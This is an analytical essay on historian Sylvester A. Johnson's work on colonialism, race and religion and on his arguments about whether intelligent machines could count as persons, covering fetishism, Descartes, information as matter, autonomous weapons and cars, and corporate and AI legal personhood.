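# Sylvester A. Johnson on race, colonialism and who counts as human in the age of AI

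## Johnson's career and his account of colonialism and race

Sylvester A. Johnson is a historian of religion and Professor of Black Studies at Northwestern University. Among scholars of religion he is known mainly for two books on Christianity, race and empire in the Atlantic world. Over the past decade he has also written and lectured on artificial intelligence. He argues that asking whether a machine could be a person revives a question European colonizers asked about Africans, namely which beings are persons and which are things. This argument relies on his history of colonialism, in which he treats race as a product of political power that has little to do with bodies.

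Johnson earned his first degree, in chemistry education, from Florida A&M University, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *A Quartet of Black Scholars Who Are Taking on New Assignments* (2022). He then studied theology and earned a doctorate at Union Theological Seminary in New York. His first book, *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity* (2004), won the American Academy of Religion's award for best first book. His second, *African American Religions, 1500–2000* (2015), came out while he was at Northwestern. There, from 2014 to 2017, he also led a team of 20 humanists and technologists who built a trial machine-learning system for research on early English texts. According to Virginia Tech's staff profile, *Sylvester Johnson*, the system used named-entity recognition, which picks out the people and places in a text, and topic modeling, which finds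 groups of words that tend to occur together. He therefore had some practical experience with machine learning before he wrote about its social meaning, though the system was very different from today's conversational ones.

In 2017 he moved to Virginia Tech, where he founded a humanities center, led an initiative called Tech for Humanity and in 2022 became associate vice provost for public interest technology. The Library of Congress appointed him to its Kluge Chair in Technology and Society for 2024. By June 2026 he was back at Northwestern, and a profile by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) described him as still writing a study of human identity in an age of intelligent machines. In July 2024, the Chautauquan Daily's *Sylvester A. Johnson to talk work on human-centered approaches to tech* had given the book's tentative title as *Do Robots Have Souls?* There was no sign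 that it had been published by December 2026. Until it appears, readers have to rely for his views on AI on essays, interviews and other people's reports of his lectures, none as long or as well documented as the two histories.

### The children of Ham

In the book of Genesis, Noah's son Ham sees his father drunk and naked, and Noah curses Ham's son Canaan to serve his brothers. Byron (2004), in a review of David Goldenberg's *The Curse of Ham*, points out that the story does not explicitly mention Black people. Many Americans of the nineteenth century nonetheless believed Ham was the ancestor of all Africans. An essay in The New York Review of Books explains that some scientists of the period proposed separate origins for white and Black people, which contradicted the Bible. The story of Ham allowed Christian defenders of slavery to claim divine authority for it while still holding that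 all human beings descended from one family, made in the image of God.

Earlier studies of the myth had covered only these pro-slavery arguments. Johnson also studied Black Christians and found that many of them claimed Ham as the father of their race. According to the publisher's summary of *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity*, the book's fundamental irony is that, by making this claim, Black Christians reinforced the idea that the race was illegitimate.

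The subtitle of Johnson's *The Myth of Ham*, *Race, Heathens, and the People of God*, suggests the problem that descent from Ham posed for Black Christians. It gave them a place in sacred history and a common ancestor with whites, but it also placed them among the heathens. In the Hebrew Bible the people of God are Israel, and Ham's descendants include the Canaanites, whose land Israel takes. White Americans who thought of their nation as chosen had cast themselves as Israel. In her endorsement of the book, the historian Judith Weisenfeld highlights the same two themes, how Black Americans negotiated an identity as both people of God and children of Ham, and how stories of American chosenness were tied to white identity.

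People who believed in Ham's curse accepted, on biblical authority, that Black people were human, but this did not change who they thought belonged to the chosen community. That distinction between being human and belonging is relevant to everything Johnson wrote later.

### Colonialism as a relation of power

Johnson's 2015 book moves from the kind of story studied in *The Myth of Ham* to the political order in which such stories were useful. In the introduction, which lays out his theory, he defines colonialism as the political order that a dominating polity administers over a subjugated people by military, economic, political and psychological means. Empire, in his account, is government through this colonial relation.

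In Johnson's view, a difference of power makes a relation colonial, and a state can hold that power over people inside its own borders. Scholars call this internal colonialism. His plainest example is the more than 300 Native American reservations within the contiguous United States. Most people picture a colony as somewhere overseas, which Johnson calls the "saltwater fallacy". He did not invent the idea of internal colonialism, and he credits colonized people with much of its development.

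Johnson applies his account of colonialism to African Americans. He complains that historians have studied them as victims of slavery but hardly ever as a colonized people, and he gives a political reason for the omission. In the usual view, African Americans have always been members of the United States, and their eventual inclusion proves the nation's promise. Describing them as colonized means that they were a subject population under a government that belonged to others, which calls that picture of the nation into question.

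Johnson writes that colonialism "is what makes race", but adds that not every instance of colonialism results in racialization, the process by which a population becomes a race. Colonial power is therefore necessary for race but not sufficient. He treats race as a form of what the French philosopher Michel Foucault called biopolitics, government that works by managing populations as living bodies. Johnson faults Foucault for ignoring Europe's overseas colonies, but thinks the neglect had one benefit. Because Foucault was not looking at skin color, he could see racism as something states do when they separate an exclusive political community from other people in the same territory.

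The argument relies heavily on Johnson's broad definition of colonialism. If colonialism doesn't require an ocean or a separate territory, then most of the histories in which races formed will contain some colonialism, and it becomes hard to say what would count as a counterexample. Johnson defends the argument through a historical narrative. He warns that the claim that race is politics takes time to demonstrate, and he covers five centuries to do so, from the trade that Portuguese merchants opened with West Africa in the 1400s to the American security state. Early chapters cover trade, the first corporations, and theories of matter that shaped how Europeans judged African religion.

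In Johnson's 2015 book, it is mostly empires and their agents who make race. In the abstract of *Red Squads and Black Radicals* (2020), he observes that scholars of racial formation have concentrated on states and oppressors, and have paid much less attention to how dissenting communities resist and take part in the making of race. The discussion starts from Weisenfeld's work on Black religious movements. It qualifies the theory more than it overturns it, since people who redefine their own race are still responding to a classification imposed by others.

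### Freedom through rule

In the most provocative part of the book, Johnson writes that the relation between freedom and slavery "has to be explained instead of being dismissed" as contradiction. Americans who know that the founders proclaimed liberty and held slaves usually call this hypocrisy, a failure to apply a good principle, but Johnson thinks that hypocrisy explains very little.

Johnson begins with a distinction from the sociologist Orlando Patterson between the myth of freedom, an ideal that inspires loyalty, and the institution of freedom, which has a history, benefits some people and does harm, as slavery does. Johnson is interested in the institution. He argues that in North America, colonial corporations and settler communities developed self-government as a Christian people ruling over others. He describes the American Revolution as a rebellion of white settlers whose success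 strengthened white rule over enslaved and free Africans. The settlers' democracy was real, and Johnson grants that the United States is the world's greatest emblem of democratic freedom, but he argues that colonialism made that democracy possible.

Religion is present throughout this history, and it did not always serve the rulers. Papal authority licensed the first Western colonies, and missionaries helped extend later ones. In New Spain, however, enslaved Africans could use the Christian Inquisition to disrupt their owners' demands. Johnson interprets their Christianity as a pursuit of specific liberties within a colonial order that also oppressed them.

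### Liberia

If freedom grew through colonial rule only among white settlers, the pattern might be particular to white people. Liberia tests this possibility, and Johnson gives it a long chapter, *Stateless Bodies, African Missions, and the Black Christian Settler Colony*.

The chapter starts with the Revolutionary War, when Britain promised freedom to Africans who fought for the Crown, and many judged this their best chance. Johnson treats the plight of these soldiers after Britain's defeat as the chief factor behind a series of Black settler colonies, first in Nova Scotia, then in Sierra Leone and later in Liberia. Many white supporters of Liberia wanted to rid the United States of free Black people and keep citizenship white, while the free Black people who went wanted to govern themselves. Van der Kraaij, in a history of nineteenth-century Liberia, writes that about 4,500 people sailed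 there between 1822 and 1847, some formerly enslaved and some born free. White private organizations arranged and paid for the voyages, with support from the US government. In 1847 the colonists proclaimed the first independent republic in Africa, without the participation of the people already living there.

Historians have usually called these events "emigrationism" or "Negro colonization", terms that the settlers and their sponsors used themselves. Johnson accepts that the words are authentic but thinks they obscure what kind of state Liberia was. In his introduction, he says that the settlers' democracy, like that of the United States, was "a colonial project of racial governance" with Christianity at its center. The settlers had won democratic freedom, but it came from ruling others. He counts this among the book's conclusions that he found disturbing and difficult to accept.

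The effects lasted. GZERO Media's *The American experiment in Liberia* reports that Liberia outlawed forced labor only by 1936, under international pressure, and traces the country's later civil war partly to tension between the settlers' descendants and indigenous Liberians. *Is Liberia a Christian Nation?*, an op-ed in the Liberian outlet The Bush Chicken, calls the belief in a Christian nation the state's foremost founding myth.

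Liberia also illustrates Johnson's claim that race is politics. By American standards the settlers and the people they governed belonged to the same race, yet Johnson calls the arrangement racial governance. That description depends on his view that the division between rulers and ruled creates race. A reader who thinks race must involve some belief about inherited bodily difference will call Liberia a colonial state but not a racial one, and the historical facts alone will not settle which description is better. Class may also explain the founding of the state as well as religion does, since many of the leading colonists were artisans, shopkeepers and small traders with an interest in secure property.

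Tryon Woods disagrees more sharply in *Marronage, Here and There* (2019). Like Johnson, he accepts that racism creates race and not the other way round, but he denies that "settler" and "freedom" are the right words for Black people in Liberia. He argues that emancipation extended the condition of slavery under new forms, and that the whole world, Liberia included, went on treating Black people and Black land as available for use. He prefers to place Liberia in the history of marronage, the flight of enslaved people to form communities of their own. His article offers a rival reading of Liberia but does not review Johnson's book.

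Johnson and Woods are each partly right. The republic's exclusion of indigenous people is hard to describe without some word like "settler", and here the evidence favors Johnson. Woods is right that the republic never had the power that white settler states had. Its founders left America because whites did not want them there, and it later came under the sway of the Firestone rubber company. A people can rule its neighbors while remaining subordinate in the world at large, and Johnson's own definition allows for this because it recognizes differences of power at more than one level. He returned to the subject in a chapter called "A Colony Called Freedom", which Virginia Tech's *Sylvester Johnson Co-Edited ‘Religion and US Empire’* (2023) lists among his contributions to a volume he edited with Tisa Wenger.

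Most African Americans never left the United States, and the book describes another way they gained partial membership. After the Civil War, the failure to build a multiracial democracy in the South confirmed to many Black Americans that they lived in a white racial state. Johnson argues that US military expansion in the following decades still drew Black loyalty to that state.

### The FBI and Black religious movements

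The last part of the book turns to the twentieth century, when African Americans were legally citizens, and examines the Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) campaigns against Black religious movements that opposed colonialism. Johnson begins with Marcus Garvey's Universal Negro Improvement Association, a worldwide organization that he argues gave rise to a family of new religions. These included the Moorish Science Temple of America and the Nation of Islam, whose members adopted a new account of their ancestry along with a new faith. The FBI subjected both to long and pervasive repression.

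In a short essay for his publisher, *Black History, American Islam, and National Security* (2016), Johnson points to a training manual the Bureau wrote in the 1950s to prepare agents for dealing with African American Muslims. He sees in it a persistent gap between how these Muslims practiced their religion and the threat the Bureau perceived. The episode had wide consequences because African Americans were the majority of Muslims in the United States until the immigration reforms of 1965. The government formed its habits of dealing with Islam by dealing with them, and Johnson traces the later treatment of American Muslims as a racial and civilizational enemy to this period.

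Johnson uses the term "colonialism" partly because Black activist movements did. In the summary of a late chapter, *Black Religion, the Security State, and the Racialization of Islam*, he notes that groups such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality linked racist government at home to American colonialism abroad. By his count, at least forty nations with some 800 million people rebelled against colonial rule between 1945 and 1960. Federal agents saw Black activism as part of the same revolt, and the FBI came to treat domestic dissenters much as an army treats an enemy. Johnson later connects this development with the militarization of the police.

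The wider record partly supports Johnson's account. He and Steven Weitzman edited *The FBI and Religion* (2017). Government Executive's *How the FBI Is Hobbled by Religious Illiteracy* (2017) reports that the book's contributors see the Bureau's conflicts with religious groups as a pattern rather than a string of mishaps. At times the Bureau explicitly aimed to protect Christianity, but being Christian did not always protect a Black church. The book includes a chapter on the persecution of the Church of God in Christ, a Black Pentecostal denomination, during the First World War. However, the Branch Davidians, besieged at Waco in 1993, were not a sect defined by race. Hostility to unfamiliar religion and fear of disloyalty can explain some of this history without a theory of colonialism. That theory is most convincing where the Bureau itself linked Black movements to revolts overseas.

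### How scholars received the 2015 book

Johnson's 2015 book, *African American Religions*, was a success with specialists. *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named it an Outstanding Academic Title for 2016. The publisher's page quotes Julius Bailey in *The American Historical Review*, who found the book's global framework persuasive, and Juan Floyd-Thomas in *Black Theology*, who admired its clarity and passion. Publishers select quotes for their praise, so these show that the main thesis found acceptance in good journals, but not what the reviewers disliked.

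The historian Benjamin Park taught Johnson's *African American Religions, 1500-2000* to master's students. In *Teaching Sylvester Johnson's African American Religions, 1500-2000*, Park (2016) found the book full of new insights and was convinced by its most provocative thesis, that African Americans who led colonization efforts often repeated the imperial patterns they were fleeing. He complained about its readability and its treatment of religion. Johnson moves from commerce to governance and from migration to surveillance, often without connecting them to African American religions, and most of the students arrived at the seminar baffled. Park came to think that Johnson had left out these connections deliberately, because he "is using religion to understand the process of colonization", while the students had expected the reverse.

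Johnson does not seem to have replied, but he had already partly answered the charge in his introduction, where he says that he is not offering a general survey of Black religion and that he hopes to reach readers with no professional interest in religion. This addresses the complaint about coverage, but not the lack of attention to what believers thought they were doing when they prayed, which is a real gap for a historian who later asks whether robots have souls.

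### Membership as a political status

The two histories support the inference that full membership in the human community has been a political status, and Johnson's later argument about machines appears to depend on this idea. This is an interpretation, since neither book states that thesis or contains a theory of personhood. The evidence is that people's standing changed when power changed, while the people stayed the same and no one discovered anything new about their bodies or minds. A free Black carpenter from Virginia was an unwanted outsider at home but became one of the rulers of a republic after crossing the Atlantic. Christians who agreed that Black people descended from Noah still excluded them from the people of God.

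If that is right, proof that a being has some human quality has never been enough to secure its standing. Such qualities may still matter to what the being deserves. Excluding Africans was unjust because they were persons all along, whatever the colonizers decided, and that judgment rests on something about them that no government conferred. The history of colonialism alone cannot establish whether anything similar is true of a machine.

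## Fetishism and the colonial line between persons and things

Johnson uses an old European word, "fetish", to connect colonialism to machines. Traders used it for objects that they thought West Africans treated as living powers, and scholars later built a theory of how "primitive" people think on it. In *Will intelligent machines become human?* (2019), a short talk at Virginia Tech, Johnson said that advances in technology will force society to ask who counts as human. In an April 2021 lecture at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, he traced that question back to the fifteenth century. Lafayette College (2021) announced the lecture as an analysis of 400 years of fetishism.

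### Gold, captives and trifles

Most later work on the word "fetish" relies on essays by the historian William Pietz. Pietz (1987) explains in *The Problem of the Fetish, II* that Portuguese sailors who reached the Senegal River in 1436 expected to find gold and social chaos, and that Portugal turned to trade after it failed to conquer the region. According to Katsipoutis-Varkanis, who reported on the Lafayette lecture for the college, Johnson said that this trade began with nonhuman goods and quickly came to include people. In fact, the trade in goods and the trade in people overlapped almost from the start. The chronicler Gomes Eanes de Zurara described how 235 captives were divided up at Lagos, in southern Portugal, in 1444.

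The Portuguese already had a word for magical objects, *feitiço*, from the Latin for "manufactured", and in 1385 their king forbade the people of Lisbon to use them. To them, an idol was a statue that stood for a false god, while a *feitiço* was something a person wore, with a power that came from the right combination of materials. On the African coast, middlemen turned the word into the pidgin *Fetisso*. Some of these middlemen were Portuguese-speaking adventurers who had settled and married there against the Crown's orders. The Dutch merchant Pieter de Marees introduced the term to northern European languages in a 1602 travel account.

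Europeans wanted gold above all, and they often got it for cloth, brass rings and shells. The Venetian trader Alvise Cadamosto, who sailed in the 1450s, was puzzled that people on the Gambia prized gold more than Europeans did and still sold it cheaply. Pietz points out that traders owed their huge profits to this supposedly false sense of value, and also despised Africans for it. By 1704, when the Dutch merchant Willem Bosman published his account of the coast, traders thought Africans misjudged the value of things because they misunderstood what those things were.

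Some of their favorite evidence concerned European technology. Cadamosto wrote that Africans thought the portholes in the bows of his ship were eyes, with which it saw where it was going. Pietz identifies this as the first case in the voyage accounts of an argument Europeans have used ever since, that people who do not understand a technology will see a supernatural agent in it. The fetish and the robot, which Johnson connects, are therefore more closely related than they first seem.

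Bosman also relied on an informant at the port of Ouidah, who told him that anyone starting an important task went outdoors and took as a god the first thing he saw, whether a dog or a stone. In a note to Pietz (1985), *The Problem of the Fetish, I*, the anthropologist R. S. Rattray objects that the informant ridiculed his own country's gods. Pietz studies what Europeans said and leaves aside what Africans believed, but others have studied those beliefs. Graeber (2005), in *Fetishism as social creativity*, describes fetishes as means of making and enforcing agreements, often between people with almost nothing in common. A signed contract also gives a piece of paper power over people, though its signers do not think the paper is alive. Matory (2018), in *The Fetish Revisited*, draws on 36 years of fieldwork to argue that Afro-Atlantic gods have a social logic no less rational than the theories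 of Marx and Freud. If Graeber and Matory are right, much of the confusion about fetishes was European.

### From travelers' tales to a theory of religion

Charles de Brosses, a French magistrate, turned the travelers' anecdotes into a theory. He coined the word *fétichisme* in 1757, by Pietz's dating, and published *On the Worship of Fetish Gods* in 1760. In the review *William Pietz*, Kangal (2023) explains that de Brosses was competing with David Hume, who had argued that polytheism was the first religion and that fear produced it. De Brosses argued that fetishism came before polytheism. In his account, a fetishist worships the tree or stone itself rather than a god it represents.

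Green, in *Fetishism, The Study Of Religion, And The Colonial Imagination*, summarizes de Brosses's proposal that religion progressed from worshipping fetishes to worshipping many gods, then one. De Brosses supported this sequence by comparing living peoples with ancient ones, and his subtitle pairs the religion of ancient Egypt with that of Black Africa in his own day. He thus treated Africans alive in 1760 as examples of a stage that Europeans believed they had left behind.

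Johnson treats this history as part of the origin of his own discipline. In the introduction to his 2015 book, he says the second chapter covers the philosophy of matter, or "understanding the nature of things as things", and how it helped shape the study of religion as a colonial enterprise. He had already worked on the subject in *The Rise of the Nacirema and the Descent of European Man* (Johnson 2012), a response to a materialist theory of religion by Manuel Vásquez. "Nacirema" is "American" backwards, an old anthropologists' joke that describes Americans as an exotic tribe.

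*On Religious Matters* (Johnson, 2015) begins at a Gambian port in 1625, where the merchant André Donelha ran into Gaspar Vaz, a young Mandinga tailor whom he knew as the slave of a neighbor in the Cape Verde Islands. Donelha was distressed to see amulets around Vaz's neck. Vaz replied that he was the nephew and heir of the town's lord and had to dress accordingly, and he took off his smock to show a rosary. Pietz, who discusses the same passage, thinks Vaz may have put on both for the occasion, to win Donelha's trust and act as his middleman. Vaz was property in the Cape Verde Islands but heir to a lordship in Gambia. He also handled sacred objects with much more calculation than the theory of fetishism allowed for in Africans.

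### Fetishism and the defense of slavery

In the Lafayette lecture, as Katsipoutis-Varkanis reported it, Johnson said that fetishism became an influential theory that "functioned to justify slavery and violence". Europeans claimed that Africans were intellectually inferior because they could not tell the nature of objects from the nature of people. The evidence that the theory served as a justification is better for later centuries than for earlier ones. Pietz thinks that the pidgin word at first helped strangers trade by more or less noncoercive means. By the early nineteenth century, Hegel was teaching that Africa had no history, that Africans worshiped the first thing that came their way, and that they depended absolutely on the kings and priests who controlled the powers of nature. Pietz comments that this account portrayed Africans as slavish by nature, and that its use in justifying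 the slave trade is obvious.

Slavery did not depend on the theory of fetishism, though. The slave trade was three centuries old when de Brosses wrote, and Christian slaveholders could appeal to the curse of Ham. Protestant merchants also accused Catholics of much the same error. Bosman thought Catholic missionaries would have more success in Africa than Protestants because Catholicism and African religion already shared "ridiculous Ceremonies", yet the Dutch did not enslave Catholics for this. The accusation was far more dangerous to people whom the accusers could already buy and sell. This fits Johnson's view that political power makes race, but it also suggests that fetishism was more an excuse for slavery than a cause of it.

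The traders knew that their captives were people. Thomas Phillips, a slave trader, recorded that a Captain Shurley made the Africans aboard his ship take a fetish oath not to swim ashore, over a cup of English beer he had made bitter with aloes. Shurley then let them out of their irons, treating them as people who could be bound by a promise.

### Descartes and the ship with eyes

European mockery of fetishes assumed a sharp difference between people and things. Johnson (2015), in *Giving up the Ghost?*, an essay for the online magazine Sacred Matters, associates this difference with the philosopher René Descartes. Descartes tried to doubt everything he could, but could not doubt that he was thinking. He concluded that he was a thing whose whole nature was to think. Matter was whatever takes up space, and it moved only by mechanical laws. Since thought takes up no space, he held that the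 soul was a different kind of substance from the body. On this view, a person who speaks to an amulet makes a basic mistake, because nothing in the amulet could be listening.

Johnson writes that such ideas made it easy for Western elites to deride Africans and Native Americans for treating things in ways that seemed fit only for people. He adds that the same view of matter led to the persecution of popular religion within Europe, and that science and commerce, as well as religion, spread this view.

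Descartes can explain only so much of this attitude, because Cadamosto told his story about the portholes almost two centuries before the *Meditations* was published in 1641. Pietz looks instead to the merchants' experience of ships, guns and goods, which worked the same way whatever anyone believed about them. That experience encouraged the idea that matter is impersonal, which doesn't require belief in immaterial souls. A strict materialist can deny that souls exist and still ridicule the amulet. Johnson therefore weakens only one support of the colonial attitude when he cites critics of the soul, such as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the cognitive scientist Julien Musolino.

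In the essay, Johnson saw irony in what Western societies have built since. By 2015 millions of iPhone owners were talking to Siri every day. A company led by the engineer Cynthia Breazeal was selling Jibo, a robot that could read bedtime stories to children, as a member of the family. To avoid a crash, some cars would brake or steer against the driver's wishes. Johnson concluded that it was becoming implausible to say that only humans can reason, or that things cannot act. In the 2021 lecture he said that the old question about humans and things was coming back "with a vengeance".

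In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and gave two ways to detect them. They could never answer sensibly whatever anyone said to them, and they would fail at some tasks however well they did others, because only reason works in every situation. Siri failed the first test in 2015, but today's conversational systems pass it, and they do better on the second every year. A follower of Descartes must now either grant that some machines have souls or admit that fluent speech was never proof of a soul.

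Marx turned the accusation of fetishism around before Johnson did. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fetishism*, he argued that in a market economy products seem to take on a life of their own while the workers who make them lose theirs. Johnson's examples differ from Marx's because a commodity only seems to act, whereas a car that brakes by itself does act, at least in the sense that its braking can determine whether it hits a pedestrian.

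Most people who talk to Siri do not believe it is a person. If people can talk to a thing without believing it is a person, then iPhone owners are not fetishists, and neither were many of the West Africans whom Europeans accused of fetishism. The comparison exposes a double standard, because Europeans treated dealings with objects as a sign of defective reason in Africans but as ordinary convenience at home. It does not show that any object has turned out to be a person.

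### Where the comparison with slavery fails

Europeans misused the distinction between persons and things, but the distinction may still be sound. The ordinary case against slavery is that it was wrong because it treated persons as things, and someone who gives up the distinction can no longer make that case.

Enslaved people also differ from machines in that there was never good reason to doubt that they had minds. In a lecture that Boston University summarized, the scholar Louis Chude-Sokei discussed enslaved inventors in the United States. The Patent Act of 1793 required applicants to be citizens and to swear an oath, and the law did not regard enslaved people as citizens or legal persons. Chude-Sokei said that they "vacillated between and among thing, human, animal, and machine". Their legal status was confused, but their inventions were clear evidence that they had minds. Chude-Sokei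 also discussed the personhood of machines such as DABUS, an AI system whose creator has tried to have patent offices accept it as an inventor. People disagree, with reason, about whether DABUS is someone who could suffer a wrong, and casting it as the slave in the comparison assumes that it is.

Johnson himself says that engineers design machines to behave like people. This makes humanlike behavior weaker evidence of personhood in a machine than in a human stranger. A careless version of the comparison also harms Black people by placing them beside machines again, as though it had once been hard to tell whether they were human.

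### Who draws the line

We learn more from colonial history about the people who made these judgments than about the beings they judged. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, cites the historian David Chidester's work on the Khoikhoi of southern Africa. Europeans recognized that the Khoikhoi had a religion when the two groups were at peace, but called them savages without one when they wanted Khoikhoi land. The Khoikhoi had not changed, so the judgment must have depended on European interests.

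Slave traders profited by turning persons into things, and technology companies may profit from confusing the two in either direction. That is a good reason to distrust a machine's owner who insists that it is only a thing, and an equally good reason to distrust one who says it is a person. Jibo's makers had a product to sell. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot from Hanson Robotics, in an effort to move its economy beyond oil. Katsipoutis-Varkanis notes that people living in the country are sometimes unable to get citizenship themselves.

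The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter argues more broadly, in her 2003 essay *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, that the West mistook one local model of the human, which she calls "Man", for the human as such. In the Renaissance, Man was a rational political subject. By the nineteenth century, he was defined by biology and economic competition. Each version cast other peoples, and Black people above all, as defective humans.

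Johnson does not cite Wynter in "Giving up the Ghost?", but her argument raises a difficulty for his. If a machine wins recognition because it talks and reasons like an educated Westerner, Man remains the standard, and the machine is merely admitted under it, perhaps ahead of people who have never met it. Johnson expects a deeper change. He writes in his abstract for Lafayette College that the new machines promise "to expose the limits of the human as a coherent category".

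Geraci, a scholar of religion, applies the colonial history to machines. He argues that comparative religion began as a tool of empire, and that the power to define a robot's consciousness would also give humans the opportunity to oppress it. He limits the argument to machines that equal humans and grants that these may never exist, so he does not assume that any present machine is a person. He goes too far in writing that the premise of questioning robot personhood "establishes the foundation for enslavement", because people have to ask whether robots are persons before they can conclude that they are.

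Geraci's own test for machine intelligence is uncomfortably close to the one that colonists applied to the Khoikhoi, since he expects humans to recognize a robot as their equal partly because it seeks a religious life. He argues more persuasively that European governments' later policy of allowing religious freedom and documenting local religions also helped them control their colonial subjects, who could win recognition for their religion and still live under foreign rule.

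## Souls, information and whether a machine could be a person

Colonial history cannot settle whether a machine could be a person. Johnson addressed that question more directly in three essays for Sacred Matters in 2016 and in later lectures. In them he makes four arguments against a fixed boundary between humans and machines, though he never lists them together: information is material, machines act, machines reason, and some human beings already include machines.

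### Information as patterned matter

The apostle Paul told his converts in Corinth that the dead would rise with a "spiritual body". In *From Bodily Resurrection to Spiritual Machines*, Johnson writes that the Corinthians had absorbed the Platonic idea that matter decays and only spirit lasts, so a body that lived forever seemed impossible to them. Paul's phrase joined body and spirit without explaining how, and Johnson compares him to a Marxist writing of "socialist capitalism". But the New Testament scholar Dale Martin argued in *The Corinthian Body* (1995) that people in antiquity commonly thought of spirit as a very fine kind of matter. If so, the phrase was not a contradiction, and Paul was closer to Johnson's own materialism than Johnson allows.

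Johnson then discussed Martine Rothblatt, an American chief executive whose LifeNaut project aims to let people live on in machines. Rothblatt and her spouse, Bina Aspen, created Bina48, a robot loaded with data about Aspen's memories, desires and ways of speaking. The project is based on the idea that a person is essentially a pattern of information, which could exist in any material able to carry it. Johnson asked whether this was only the old dualism of soul and body in a new form, and promised to return to the subject in his next essay.

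*From Sophia to Silicon* deals mainly with what information is. Many religions have imagined wisdom as a being who brings knowledge to humans, such as the Greek Sophia or the Yoruba Òrúnmìlá, and people still tend to picture information as something ghostly that passes between bodies. Johnson tests this idea by following a photograph from a smartphone to Facebook. The phone turns light into a grid of several million dots, converts each dot into a string of 1s and 0s, and stores these by rearranging the material of its storage medium. When the user uploads the photo, Facebook's hard drives arrange their own magnetic particles in a matching pattern. Nothing leaves the phone, and there are now two copies of the file. Johnson concludes that information is a patterned arrangement of matter.

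Johnson extends the account to living things. In DNA, the order of four chemical units along a strand of about three billion pairs determines which proteins a cell can build. Scientists have stored films, music and books in DNA and read them back, which he takes as evidence that machines and organisms hold information of the same kind. When a child keeps hearing the word "cup" while looking at a cup, the child's brain grows new connections between the cells that respond to each.

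These examples are good evidence that information always needs something physical to carry it. Johnson makes the stronger claim that information *is* the physical arrangement, but his own example counts against this. Smartphones store photos as electric charges, conventional hard drives store them magnetically, and DNA stores them chemically. A photo saved in all three would be the same photo, though the physical arrangements would be very different. They would share only a code that lets a machine rebuild the image from each. Information therefore depends on matter but is not identical to any one arrangement of it, just as a song is not any one recording. This does not bring back the ghost, since a song does nothing until somebody plays it, but it leaves Johnson's worry about dualism unanswered. The philosopher John Searle had raised the same worry in 1980, when he accused AI researchers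 of a leftover dualism for thinking that the right program would be a mind on any hardware.

The photo example also weakens the hope of living forever by uploading. If the original file stays on the phone, the original person stays in her body and dies there. Two copies cannot both be the same person as the original, because they are not the same person as each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted this and concluded that identity matters less than people suppose. He thought it matters more that someone in the future carries on one's memories and character. Rothblatt could defend LifeNaut this way, but she would then be offering customers a successor, which is less than most people mean by eternal life.

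Bina48 does not meet even that standard. The uploaded photo is an exact copy, but nobody has copied the connections in Aspen's brain. Engineers gave the robot records about her, and Johnson himself says that a record on a disk is a different pattern from the living connections that make up a memory. A long biography also contains a lot of information about its subject, but the subject does not live on in it.

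### Soldiers, missiles and drivers

Machines now do things that kill people. Johnson wrote *To Let Live and Make Die* after Dallas police killed a suspect with a robot and a driver, Joshua Brown, died in a Florida crash while his Tesla was running its Autopilot software. His main example is a missile. A pilot picks a target several miles away, fires and flies home. The missile recognizes the target with its own sensors, steers around obstacles, follows the target if it moves and selects the exact point to hit.

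Johnson compares the missile to a soldier ordered to kill. The soldier works out for himself how to carry out the order, and no one would deny that he acted, even though the idea was someone else's. Johnson thinks it is equally evasive to say that the missile merely follows its program, since the program makes it interpret its surroundings and adjust.

The missile is like a soldier in that it can steer and improvise. But a soldier can also refuse an order, and a court can convict him for carrying out a plainly unlawful one because he was able to weigh reasons against it. The missile cannot consider whether the killing is justified. Johnson's argument therefore shows that the missile has agency in the sense that it can pursue a goal flexibly, but not the kind of agency that makes someone answerable.

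The Tesla crash supports him less. Autopilot assisted a human driver, and in 2017 federal investigators blamed the crash on a truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention. They also found that the car's design had allowed Brown to rely too much on the software. They could explain his death without treating the car as an agent. Johnson also imagines a fully autonomous car that must either hit a child or swerve into a tree. He recognizes a danger in his proposal, which is that the manufacturer might escape responsibility if the car were the legal agent.

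Johnson's best evidence that the law was already changing was a February 2016 letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Google was planning a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and had asked how to apply rules that define the driver as the occupant behind the steering controls. NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, since no occupant could drive. Johnson presents this as a machine gaining a status that only humans had held. But when he quotes the key sentence, he uses an ellipsis in place of the words that describe the system as "an item of motor vehicle equipment".

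In the letter, NHTSA interpreted vehicle safety rules and gave Google less than it wanted. Brakes still needed a foot control, even if a computer did the driving, unless Google got an exemption or the rules changed. NHTSA limited its interpretation to the facts Google had described and warned that it might revoke the interpretation. It also said that it does not approve vehicles. Katsipoutis-Varkanis was therefore wrong to write, in her report of Johnson's 2021 lecture, that the developer had received approval for its cars to be drivers of record.

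The letter does support the smaller point that "driver" is the name of a job, which an agency could assign to a piece of equipment without making it a person. California has since separated that job from responsibility for it. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in force since July, allows a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a notice to the manufacturer.

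### Corporations and the law on AI personhood

Johnson also points out that American law already recognizes persons that are not human. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court let a for-profit company claim protection under a religious freedom statute, and he thinks AI systems could gain a similar status. He is right that legal personhood does not require a human body, but the Court reasoned that protecting the company protected the religious liberty of the humans who owned and controlled it.

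Johnson's comparison passes over an old distinction, which Hoel and Aguirre (2026) draw in *The Rights Monster*, between natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, and juristic persons, which have some of the same rights because this is practical. They trace juristic personhood to a commentary on church law that Pope Innocent IV wrote in 1250. It allowed monasteries certain rights, but of a different kind from a human being's, because a monastery has no soul. A machine could likewise become a juristic person without anyone believing it was a natural person. Hoel and Aguirre oppose giving machines even this status, and warn that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, which would in practice give the agent a corporation's rights.

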